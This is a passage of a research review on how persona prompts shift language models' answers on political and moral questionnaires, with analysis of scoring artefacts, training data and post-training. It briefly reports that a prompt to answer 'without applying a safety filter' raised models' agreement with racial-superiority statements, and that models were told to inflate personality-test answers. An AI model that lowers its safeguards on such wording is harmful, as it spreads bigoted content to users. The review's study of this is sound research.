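Prediction did better than role-play in all 13 combinations of country and language for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, and in only seven for Claude. The models clearly know more about these countries than role-play fully brings out. One possible reason is that "as if you are from Jordan" lets the model answer as an unusual Jordanian or present its own default answers as Jordanian, while a question about someone else points more directly to what is typical there.

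For a company that wants to know whether a system prompt could make its chatbot preach, role-play is a more relevant test than prediction, and a high gain from prediction is weak evidence of that risk. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, models had to answer as the persona, and purity still varied more than any other foundation. The experiment didn't compare their answers with those of real devout people, so it can't show whether the role-play was accurate.

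Refusals complicate the comparison slightly. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, and it refused most often in Arabic. Its gains are averaged over only the questions it answered, so refusals don't lower its score, even though refusing is one of the clearest ways a model can resist steering.

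## How questionnaires and rating scales produce differences between dimensions

If a persona changes a model's purity ratings more than its fairness ratings, the model may find purity easier to shift. But the questionnaire could also be responsible. The argument for that explanation has three steps:

1. Dimensions differ in how many questions measure them, how much each question counts, how the questions are worded and how much room the scale leaves for movement.
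2. These differences can change the scores even if a model treats every dimension alike.
3. So the questionnaire produces part of the difference in movement between dimensions.

The first step is clearly true of the tests in use, while the second can be shown with simple arithmetic in some cases but needs experiments in others. The conclusion is vague about the size of the effect, since "part" of a difference could mean nearly all of it or almost none. The effect can also favour either dimension.

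### How the Political Compass turns answers into scores

To reconstruct the Political Compass's unpublished scoring rule, Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and recorded the scores. They then fitted a formula in which each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula was typically off by about 0.003 points on 50 sets they had kept out of the fitting.

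Under the formula, changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for each of the 18 economic items and 0.47 points for each of the 43 social items. Even the economic item with the smallest effect (0.75 points) moves the score more than the social item with the largest (0.57 points).

Suppose a persona makes a model completely reverse five economic answers and five social ones, with all the changes on each axis pointing the same way:

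economic: 5 × 1.11 ≈ 5.6 points

social: 5 × 0.47 ≈ 2.4 points

Economics now looks more than twice as easy to move. But if the persona reverses half the items on each axis, the scores move equally:

economic: 9 × 1.11 ≈ 10 points

social: 21.5 × 0.47 ≈ 10 points

The economic axis has fewer items, but their heavier weights make up for this. Whether economic scores shift more easily than social ones therefore depends on whether a persona changes a certain number of answers or a certain share of them. The share matters more for a broad label such as "right-wing authoritarian", which has implications for most items on both axes. A narrow conviction affects only a few items. The compass has six questions about sex, so a persona that changed only those answers could move the social score by at most about 2.8 points, even if the model adopted it completely. Changing six economic answers could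 move the economic score by 6.7 points.

The economic score is also noisier because it is based on fewer items. If a model picks answers at random, its score has a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Two such runs would differ by roughly 2.2 points on the economic axis and 1.4 on the social axis, so someone comparing one run with a persona to one without could mistake noise for a larger shift in economic views than in social ones. In practice, Debevc and colleagues found that total variation was similar on both axes, because the models' economic answers depended less on how the prompt was worded.

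### Answering habits that look like opinions

Agreement counts equally in both directions on the economic items, but on the social items it counts one way on 12 and the other way on 31. A model that strongly disagrees with everything therefore scores about 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. If it switched to strongly agreeing with everything, its social score would move by almost nine points and its economic score would hardly change.

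This could affect comparisons between personas. In Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment with three-word labels, the largest models moved further on the social axis than on the economic one. If one label made the models more likely to agree with statements than the other did, some of that gap could come from the tendency to agree rather than from a change in social views.

Debevc and colleagues presented the options in four arrangements, reversing the order of the answers, the letters or numbers attached to them, both, or neither. Averaging over the four cancels a preference for the first option or for the letter A, but not a preference for agreeing.

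It isn't clear that models share the human tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that this tendency has an effect of around 10% in surveys of people. Braun gave GPT-4o and four open models nine classification tasks based on legal texts. One version of each question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked for a yes or a no. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent named option. When the question began "Do you disagree", four of the five models still said "no" more often, although "no" now meant the opposite.

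So these models tended to answer "no", whatever that answer implied. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and a question about a contract clause is quite different from one about taxes. But the result is a good reason to check for a bias towards "no" as well as towards "yes".

An instruction with no political content sometimes affects one axis much more than the other. Debevc and colleagues tried a prompt telling models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a short answer before choosing an option, this prompt moved the social score in the same direction in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The economic score never moved by more than 0.81. Without a persona, the prompt raised average agreement by more than one step on the four-step scale for statements about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states,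 and astrology.

The astrology answers suggest that the models were going along with whatever statement they saw, although some statements gained much more agreement than others. Someone who saw only the coordinates could mistake this for a sign that the models' social views were easier to change.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has less protection against such habits. Each foundation's score is an average of its ratings, so a persona that makes a model give lower ratings in general will lower every score. This may explain why the sceptical statistician persona in the role-play experiment by Costa and colleagues lowered fairness, loyalty, authority and purity by almost the same amount, between 0.90 and 0.93 points, and care by 1.20. The drop in purity looks more like part of a general tendency to give lower ratings than a view about chastity.

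### Room on a scale from 0 to 5

If a model's average rating is close to 5, its ratings can't vary much from one persona to another without pulling the average down. The limit follows from the definition of variance. Every rating x lies between 0 and 5, so x² can't be larger than 5x. If the average rating is m, the average of x² is therefore at most 5m, and:

variance = average of x² − m² ≤ 5m − m² = m(5 − m)

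standard deviation ≤ √(m(5 − m))

Ratings reach this limit only if every one is 0 or 5. The limit is 2.5 points when the average is 2.5, and 1.5 points when the average is 4.5.

Susceptibility is a standard deviation across personas, so the limit applies to it. The table uses the average ratings without a persona as a stand-in for m. The last column shows each foundation's average susceptibility as a share of its limit. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.55 for fairness to 0.98 for purity. The limits and shares are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the paper.

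| Foundation | Average rating, no persona | Highest possible standard deviation | Share of the limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 2.50 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.50 | 0.36 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 2.44 | 0.40 |

After this adjustment, the foundations are almost equally susceptible. Purity goes from about 1.8 times as susceptible as fairness to about 1.2 times. It is still the most susceptible foundation, and the scale can't explain why it varied more than loyalty and authority, which had slightly more room to vary.

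The calculation is rough, mainly because the ratings without a persona may differ from the average over the hundred personas. Such a difference matters most near the top of the scale. If fairness averaged 4.0 across the personas, its share would fall from 0.34 to about 0.28, and if it averaged 4.6, its share would rise to about 0.41, slightly above purity's. Purity's share would hardly change if its average rose from 1.95 to 2.5.

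The limit also applies to each question separately, but the table uses averages for whole foundations. Two questions with average ratings of 3 and 5 have limits of 2.45 and 0, or about 1.2 on average, while a single question rated 4 on average, the midpoint of the two, has a limit of 2. So even if the stand-in averages were right, the shares in the table would be too low, possibly by different amounts for different foundations.

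A more basic objection is that dividing by the limit treats the high average as a property of the scale, when it may partly reflect the resistance that researchers want to measure. A rating of 4.41 leaves little room to go up, but a persona could lower it by more than four points. If many personas had led the models to rate fairness low, the average would have dropped and the limit would have risen. The rating may have stayed high because the models resist lowering it, or because few of the hundred personas called for a lower one.

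The number of answer options also affects how far a score moves when an answer changes. A change covers at least half the scale on the World Values Survey's three-option question about respect for authority, but can cover as little as a ninth on its ten-point question about God.

Rating scales don't always space their answers evenly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a 2026 paper on instrument-dependent political bias in language models, uses a Swiss voting questionnaire that scores its four answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100. Changing a mild no to a mild yes therefore moves the score twice as far as changing a mild yes to a firm one. The paper also leaves out eight of the 75 questions, which asked respondents to distribute a budget, because their format didn't suit the analysis. This removed some of the fiscal questions on which left and right often differ most sharply.

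### Questions that give away what they measure

A dimension can look easier to shift if its questions make it more obvious how a persona should answer. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed eight open models items from standard questionnaires for Schwartz's values and for personality, each with a definition, and asked whether the item measured the thing defined. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires. They averaged 0.09 for realistic replies to users' questions, although human raters had linked those replies to the same values and traits.

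Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to make them less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The models' answers to items about the same personality trait became much less consistent, and the share of variation that the trait explained fell from 0.49 to 0.24. For values, the share fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance.

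In the part of the study most relevant to steering, seven of the models answered as a man or woman, a younger or older person, someone on the left or right, and someone with or without a university education. On the 40-item values questionnaire, the changes in their answers resembled the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60. When Song and colleagues instead measured the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions, the average similarity was −0.03.

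The right-wing persona scored 0.70 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies, so the changes in its replies mostly went against the human pattern. The left-wing persona scored higher on both, at 0.86 and 0.65. The large gap between the two personas appeared only in the replies, so a comparison based on the questionnaire alone would have missed it.

The two methods measure related things in people, since participants tended to identify with replies that matched their own questionnaire results. But the models didn't write the replies, and Song and colleagues didn't test the Political Compass or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It isn't known whether the purpose of a statement about chastity is more obvious than that of one about justice. If it is, purity could shift more than other values on the questionnaire but not in conversation.

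### Whether the scores predict behaviour

A test can be biased between dimensions and still measure something real. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations do so in 17 models. When the items were reworded, most models' answers stayed about as consistent as people's. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 28% of the racism items.

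The scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For instance, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism. But the scores were poor predictors of what the models did in other tasks. Models that scored low on racism tended to show more bias when they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For purity, Jung and colleagues found at best a weak correlation between the questionnaire and advice on real dilemmas from Reddit.

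This comparison is between models without personas, so a questionnaire could fail to rank the 17 models by their behaviour and still detect that one model has become more traditional. Debevc and colleagues tested personas outside the questionnaire by having the same models detect hate speech. Political personas that moved compass scores by several points had only modest effects on the models' judgments. A smaller effect is unsurprising, because detecting hate speech depends less on politics than answering the Political Compass does, but it is still a reason not to treat the compass shift as a change in everything the model does.

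Sakhawat and colleagues similarly found no significant link between 26 models' political scores and their errors in judging the slant of 1,063 news articles. With so few models, a modest link would be easy to miss.

### Choosing an option or writing an answer

According to Sakhawat and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Röttger and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt and restricting the answer could change a model's Political Compass result. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven newer models ten rewordings based on that paper, the wording explained less than 2% of the variation on each axis they list. The rewordings changed the instructions around the questions, but the models still had to pick an option.

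*Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-ended answers to its multiple-choice questions because people usually ask chatbots for text, not for a number on a scale. But somebody then has to convert the text into a score. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, when models wrote text before choosing an option, their choice matched any clearly stated position 95% of the time, but only 75% for the smallest model.

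In a small matched comparison, writing before answering moved average scores by 0.65 points on the economic axis and 0.72 on the social axis, but both shifts could be due to chance. A larger comparison used the Qwen 3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Switching reasoning on reduced the typical spread of scores across prompts by 44% on the social axis but only 15% on the economic axis. Both modes used the same questions and weights, so the different number of items can't explain why the reductions differed. But the modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

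"Forced choice" can also mean choosing between two statements instead of rating each one. This is useful if models rate some things highly because they sound good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 personas with known personality profiles. They instructed the models to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The second instruction significantly improved the apparent personality in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated statements one at a time, but in only four when they chose between statements that were about equally flattering.

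The drawback was that the answers matched the intended personas somewhat less closely, though Okada and colleagues point out that the paired version also collected half as many answers. The results may not carry over from personality to politics, but the method seems well suited to moral foundations, because a model that has to choose between equally appealing statements about fairness and purity can't give both a 5.

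A forced-choice format would also create a new problem if researchers simply counted the choices, because every choice for purity would be a choice against another foundation. Fairness could then appear to fall even though the persona had changed only purity. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model that estimates each trait separately.

The response format doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways to handle emotions or rated all three. Every significant link between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats.

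### What a comparison within one questionnaire can rule out

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires like theirs are sensitive to wording and format, but argue that their results don't depend on any single position being accurate because they compare positions within one questionnaire. They also point out that coding the five answers as 0 to 4 instead of −2 to 2, or stretching the distance between them evenly, would not change the relative movements.

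Comparing models on a single axis holds the questionnaire constant. If two models answer the same economic questions under the same personas, the number of items, their weights and their wording are identical, so none of these can by itself explain why one model moves further. Differences in the models' answering habits still could.

The defence is weaker for comparisons between axes. Economic and social questions differ in number, weight and wording even within the same test, and a uniform change to the answer codes doesn't remove those differences. The 25-point difference between the economic and society spans in the audit by Bućan and colleagues could therefore come partly from the questions, some of which count towards more than one axis.

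Some comparisons between axes are more reliable. With compound personas, the axis that shifted further depended on which pair of opposite corners was compared. The questions and scoring were the same for both pairs, so a fixed bias towards one axis can't explain the reversal.

Other comparisons would be fairer if they divided a model's shift by the difference between real groups on the same questions, because heavily weighted items and scores bunched near one end of the scale affect people's results too. Song and colleagues make a similar comparison for whole value profiles. Relative to the spread of scores within a profile, demographic personas shifted the models' questionnaire answers by 0.67 to 0.71, while the real groups differed by 0.20. The same calculation for each foundation would show whether the models' purity scores shift too far or people differ more about purity than about fairness.

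## Training text as an explanation

A model has to learn what a traditionalist thinks about chastity from its training text, because questionnaires don't include that information. The training text might therefore explain why some dimensions shift more easily than others.

The argument has three premises. Models learn from text which views usually go with which labels. People write about some of these links much more often and consistently than about others. The more often and consistently the text links a view to a label, the more easily that label brings out the view.

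There is good evidence that models learn such links. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) asked three small chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the models' activations. A simple linear formula could use these activations to predict a politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists calculate from voting records. The prompts gave only a name and said that the person was a politician, so the models must have learned the person's politics in training. The formula also worked when the models imitated news outlets such as Fox News. But it covers a single liberal–conservative scale, so it can't show whether the models represent economic views better than social ones.

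The premise that better coverage makes a view easier to bring out is less certain. If it is true, four things should follow:

- Models from different developers should find the same positions easy or hard, because developers train on similar public text.
- The pattern should already exist in base models.
- Models should struggle with combinations of views that few people write about.
- They should struggle with questions that need local knowledge, such as how much people in a country trust its courts.

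### Similar shifts in seven models

Bućan and colleagues calculated how far each extreme persona moved each model's answer to each of the 70 questions. They checked whether the largest shifts came on the same questions in different models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81 for the economic right persona, 0.79 for the authoritarian, 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for the libertarian. When the team shuffled the questions at random, the average almost never exceeded 0.05. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions.

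The coverage argument predicts this, but so do other explanations. Bućan and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish shared training text from skill at following instructions, similar habits in post-training, or developers training one model on another's output. The personas also state their views at length, and seven human actors given the same script would probably agree about which answers to change, even if they had read different books.

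The correlations were only 0.34 to 0.46 with moderate personas, and agreement grew as the prompts became more forceful. This is some evidence against shared text as the main reason for the agreement, since shared text might be expected to produce the most agreement when a prompt contains little detail and the models have to fill in the rest. It isn't decisive, because moderate personas may also cause smaller shifts, which random variation would obscure more easily.

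Results from vaguer prompts are better evidence. In the role-play experiment by Costa and colleagues, the models had to fill in most of the moral views themselves, and purity still varied more than care and fairness in every model. But similar post-training could explain even this result.

### Political content in the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studied three open models whose training data hardly overlap: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. It sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four pre-training datasets. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and a third judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as free markets or stricter limits on migration.

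About 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. The four datasets had very similar overall stances on the eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.96. Developers who collect their data separately can therefore end up with similar political text, which makes the first prediction more plausible.

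Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting advice websites, using 72 versions of each statement and prompt. Across the eight policies, the models' stances correlated at 0.88 on average with those in their training data. The base version of OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pre-training dataset. After the first stage of post-training, its correlation with that stage's data was 0.96. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly concludes that post-training left the partisan structure inside Llama 3.1 8B intact.

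These results only partly fit the second prediction because they concern the models' default views. A model could absorb left-leaning defaults from its training text and still answer well as a conservative. Each correlation is also based on only eight policies, and Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model. For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and could be due to chance.

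### Rare combinations

Models come closer to familiar combinations of views than to unfamiliar ones, which fits the third prediction. Debevc and colleagues suggest that some combinations may be rarer in training data or that post-training may have altered them, but they tested neither idea.

Ceron and colleagues' method could test whether models have trouble with the authoritarian left because its combination of views is rare in training text. The method can assign one document a stance on several policies, so someone could compare the number of documents that favour both a larger welfare state and tougher policing with the number that favour a larger welfare state and lighter policing. The published counts are for each policy separately. If the first combination turned out to be common, rarity would be a poor explanation.

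### Models built for one language

Wedgwood and colleagues compared their four general models with three regional ones: Jais-2-8B for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. If training on local text provides local knowledge, the regional models should do well on their home countries. The table shows the gain in agreement when each model predicted how someone from the country would answer.

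| Model | Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Russia | India (in Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional model | −0.022 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.081 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.108 |

None of the regional models beat any of the general ones. They did a little better when the prompt didn't ask for a prediction. When told to answer as if from Russia, YandexGPT gained 0.020, compared with 0.012 for GPT-5.4 and 0.006 for Qwen. Airavata beat GPT-5.4 when the prompt only mentioned that the user was from India. These differences are too small to conclude much from.

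The comparison isn't a fair test of the coverage argument, although the result appears to count against it. Jais and YandexGPT have 8 billion parameters and Qwen has 235 billion, so the regional models may contain more information about their home countries and still be worse at using it to make predictions. The measure may also put them at a disadvantage, since a regional model whose default answers were already close to those of local people would have less room to improve. That can't fully explain Jais's result, though, because its predictions moved away from the answers of the people surveyed.

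Text in a language also does not always describe what its speakers believe. A Jordanian newspaper has little reason to mention that most Jordanians consider God important, whereas a foreign journalist or survey researcher might state this outright. Much of the text that describes speakers' beliefs may therefore be in English.

The comparison also pools all the survey questions. Local knowledge should matter most for questions about institutions, where the general models do badly. A better test would compare a regional and a general model of the same size using only the questions about trust in courts and the civil service.

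### Whether topics with more text move more

The coverage argument was supposed to explain differences between dimensions, so it matters which dimensions people write about most. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave the Political Compass Test to 14 models, from BERT, a small early model, to GPT-4. On average, the models were 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic one. Feng and colleagues suggested that people discuss social issues more on social media because economic issues require more background knowledge.

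The pattern may instead reflect a general tendency to agree or to disagree. The BERT-type models had to fill the gap in a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement". Under the Political Compass's scoring rule, either tendency could produce it without any political views.

Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the argument. They gave RoBERTa, another small early model, extra pre-training on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either Reddit or the news. These are the average changes in its scores:

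| Extra training text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Reddit text changed the social score more, and news text changed the economic score more. Feng and colleagues think this is because the news covers economics more, while political arguments on social media are often about culture wars. If they are right, the topics in the text affect which score changes more.

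The averages need some caution, however. Left-wing Reddit text alone moved RoBERTa's social score by 6.00 points, from 2.97 to −3.03. The average over three sets of text was only 1.60, so shifts in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out. The team also didn't measure how much of each set was about economics. The experiment changed the model's defaults, so it doesn't show how well the model would follow a persona prompt. More text and longer training didn't keep moving the scores further from the centre, and the economic scores stayed close to it.

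Ceron and colleagues counted documents by topic. The next table shows totals from their published counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, the pre-training datasets for Falcon2 and Pythia. A document can count towards more than one policy.

| Policy | Documents taking a side | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 6,269 | 76% |
| Law and order | 4,332 | 43% |
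| Free-market economic policy | 3,841 | 26% |
| Environmental protection | 2,430 | 78% |
| Cuts in public spending and debt | 2,400 | 28% |
| Larger welfare state | 2,386 | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 2,133 | 59% |
| Stricter limits on migration | 1,506 | 46% |

A liberal society is by far the most common topic in the training text. If the amount of text determined how easily a dimension moves, positions on social questions should move more easily than economic ones, which is the opposite of the common hypothesis. The results from persona prompts are mixed. Most models moved further on the social axis than on the economic one under the three-word labels that Bernardelle and colleagues used, but in the audit by Bućan and colleagues, the society axis, the closest match to "liberal society", moved less than the economics axis.

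The gap in coverage also depends on how one groups the policies. Free markets, spending cuts and welfare together have 8,627 entries, while liberal society and law and order together have 10,601, only 23% more. A gap of that size is unlikely to have a large effect on steerability.

None of the eight policies is about religion or purity, so the counts don't measure how well the text covers either subject. In a separate analysis of topics, Christianity stood out in right-leaning documents. But a sermon that doesn't mention politics would probably count as neutral, and a model could learn a lot from it about how believers talk about God.

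### The amount of text and its consistency

Someone who accepts the coverage argument could reply that consistency matters more than quantity. Suppose a model's training data contain 100,000 passages about traditionalists and tax, of which 55% describe them as wanting lower taxes and 45% as wanting higher ones. Another 10,000 passages are about traditionalists and chastity, and 95% of these describe them as valuing it. One simple measure of consistency is:

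consistency = |share of passages for − share of passages against|

This gives 0.10 for tax and 0.90 for chastity. A model that learned these shares would answer with high confidence about chastity and low confidence about tax, even though its training text contained ten times as much about tax.

This version of the argument fits the purity results quite well, since it would explain why a short description of a Christmas traditionalist could raise purity ratings so much. But it can explain almost anything after the fact. If a dimension with little text shifts easily, one can say the text was consistent, and if a dimension with a lot of text is hard to shift, one can say the text was contradictory. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure consistency before they measured steerability.

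The shares in the table of policies show how many documents favour a policy, whoever wrote them. They don't measure this kind of consistency, which depends on how many documents link the policy to a particular label. For example, opinion on law and order is fairly evenly divided in the data as a whole, but conservatives may still be almost unanimous about it.

### How richly models represent political views

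Two models trained on similar text may not learn the same amount from it. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) compared Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models of similar size. It used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split their activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama.

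Gemma was also easier to steer. It answered as both a liberal and a conservative, whereas Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. In an early test of activation steering, Gemma's probability of giving a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100% to 45%, and Llama's only from 96% to 80%. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's most important political features, the model began to refuse much more often. Kabir concludes that a refusal that looks like a safety rule can mean that the model lacks the concepts to argue for a position.

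The evidence for this attractive idea is fairly limited. It comes from only two models, and any other difference between them could explain why one is easier to steer. The number of features depends partly on the autoencoder, which differed between the two models. Switching off 71 features may also have damaged Gemma's general ability, as Kabir acknowledges.

Other studies found clear political structure in Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Neutral Mask*, a linear readout of the model's activations gave a Republican politician's tweet a higher score than a Democrat's about 93.5% of the time. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that activation steering reliably moved the model's Political Compass scores in either direction. The results may still be compatible, because recognising a conservative tweet is easier than arguing as a conservative.

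Kabir's results by topic are a problem for the coverage argument. When told to answer as a conservative while reading arguments for one side or the other, Llama gave its most conservative answers on gun control and on welfare and poverty, but mostly liberal ones on abortion and climate. That partly fits the common hypothesis. But Gemma also gave noticeably more conservative answers on abortion and traditional values. If similar training text made the same topics easy or hard to shift in every model, the two models should have differed less. Some topics had as few as three test statements, though, so the details may not be reliable.

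Kabir didn't examine the training data of either model. Gemma may have been trained on more political text, learned more from the same text, or had different post-training.

### An experiment that could settle it

No published study seems to have tested whether the amount of training text about a dimension affects how far a persona prompt moves a model on it. Feng and colleagues changed the training text and Ceron and colleagues measured it, but both studies measured models' defaults rather than their steerability. Kabir measured steerability but not the training text.

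Researchers could test the link with an invented political movement, whose views could not already be in any model's training data. They would write documents describing its members' opinions on tax, surveillance, chastity and God. For each topic, they would vary the number of documents and the share that agree on what members believe, for example from 100 to 10,000 documents and from 60% to 100% agreement. They would then continue pre-training several copies of an open base model, each on a different set of documents, and prompt each copy to answer as a member of the movement.

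Each topic should have the most text in some copies of the model, and the movement should favour chastity in some copies and oppose it in others. Otherwise the results could reflect the topic or the model's starting position rather than the amount of text. If the coverage argument is right, the model's answers should move further when there are more documents and when the documents agree, and answers on tax and chastity should move about equally when their coverage is equal. If answers on chastity still moved less, the cause would have to be something else, such as what the model had learned before the experiment. Putting the same copies through post-training and repeating the questions would show whether that stage makes some of the movement's views harder to bring out than others.

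## Post-training and safety tuning as an explanation

A model may have learned exactly what an authoritarian believes and still not answer like one, because its developer trained it to avoid such answers. The argument that this explains the differences between dimensions runs as follows:

1. In post-training, developers reward answers that show care, treat people equally and avoid harm.
2. Authoritarian, exclusionary and purity-based answers often conflict with those aims.
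3. A model gives an answer less readily if its training penalised similar answers, even when a persona calls for it.
4. So authority, loyalty and purity move less than economics.

The second premise is much stronger for some answers than for others. Developers train models to reject claims such as one race being superior to another, but they have no obvious reason to penalise a high rating for chastity. The third premise leaves out that post-training also aims to make models follow instructions, including instructions to play a character. A tuned model that plays a hardline authoritarian has therefore been trained both to express the character's views and to reject them, and the argument doesn't establish which training has the stronger effect.

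If post-training protects liberal answers, models should also be harder to move towards authority than away from it. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, however, the models started near the middle and moved further towards authority than towards liberty.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 paper by Santurkar and colleagues that Bućan and colleagues cite, found that models tuned with human feedback mostly matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. Debevc and colleagues describe the usual explanation, that the people who rate answers during post-training pass on their own liberal values. In the 2023 study, telling the models to answer as members of other demographic groups did little to correct the skew. But those models are more than three years old, and a demographic label says less about someone's views than a political persona does, so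 the steering may have failed because the models were weak or the labels uninformative.

Post-training could make a value harder to shift in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. The model might refuse to answer, it might give a milder or different answer, or tuning might weaken the link between the model's internal representation of the value and its answers.

### Refusals

Refusals were very rare in the questionnaire experiments. The models tested by Debevc and colleagues refused 0.04% of the time when asked to explain their answers to social items as authoritarian leftists. In the main audit by Bućan and colleagues, only six of the 63,700 answers were still refusals after one retry.

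Requiring a model to choose one of five labels might hide some reluctance, so Bućan and colleagues ran a check in which DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 could explicitly choose to refuse. It refused 5 of 420 times: once in the 140 responses it gave as the extreme authoritarian, and four times in the 280 it gave as the extreme libertarian or the extreme economic leftist. These numbers are too small to compare, but there is no sign that the model was especially resistant to giving authoritarian answers. In the follow-up that combined economics with government, the only three refusals came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not playing a persona.

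The check covered only the model that moved least in the main audit. Bućan and colleagues suggest that content filtering might contribute to DeepSeek's narrow range, since other research has documented such filtering in Chinese models on Taiwan. Filtering seems doubtful as a general explanation, because the two models that moved most, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, are also Chinese.

Other studies found more refusals. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer as a conservative in Kabir's tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer to about a fifth of Wedgwood and colleagues' prediction questions. A model that chooses "strongly agree" on a questionnaire might also refuse to write a speech in favour of a police state. The written answers in the experiment by Debevc and colleagues partly address this concern, but they were short and came from fairly small open models. So refusal probably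 can't explain why some dimensions move less on questionnaires, though it may matter more for other tasks.

### Milder answers

A model can adopt a persona and still tone it down. This may have happened in the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, where models playing leftist authoritarians recommended restorative justice. Post-training could have made the models more likely to give humane answers about punishment, or the models could have treated such views as typical of leftists.

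Telling these models not to apply a safety filter mainly shifted their social scores, which seems to support the post-training explanation. But it also raised their agreement with astrology, which no safety policy forbids, so at least part of the effect was general compliance.

Another result points towards missing information as the explanation. Debevc and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lutz and colleagues, which found that detailed descriptions of a persona's values worked much better than short labels at producing answers that clash with what one would expect of the persona. If training had blocked those answers, extra detail shouldn't have helped much, although a forceful description might also overcome a weak trained tendency to avoid them.

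In the 2026 audit, models showed little sign of softening their answers on the government axis. The extreme authoritarian persona moved the average score almost to the authority end, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. Neutral answers also fell from 37.93% without a persona to less than 1% under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas.

The audit found a limit on the economic axis, which the argument doesn't predict. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview all gave less left-wing economic answers when playing the most radical leftist than when playing the leftist one step milder. Bućan and colleagues call this *saturation*, meaning that a stronger prompt produces no further movement or reverses some of it. When they measured distance on the economic and society axes together, only Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less under the more radical persona.

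Bućan and colleagues mention safety guardrails as one possible cause, along with diminishing returns near the edge of what the models have learned, oddities in the prompts and the limits of the questionnaire. They don't claim to know which is right. They treat the count of five as descriptive because formal tests of saturation gave different results depending on the unit of analysis.

The questionnaire seems at least as likely a cause as guardrails. The average economic score under the most radical persona was 92 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. A revolutionary who considers all wealth theft might also reject a moderate reform that the quiz counts as left-wing, because it would keep capitalism alive. A milder leftist would agree with the reform and score further left.

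Neutral answers don't explain the retreat, since models gave them only 1.92% of the time when playing the radical leftist. The models could still have softened their answers from "strongly agree" to "agree", which a count of neutral answers would miss. If safety tuning caused that softening, it affected left-wing economics as well as the values the argument singles out.

### Comparing base and tuned models from the inside

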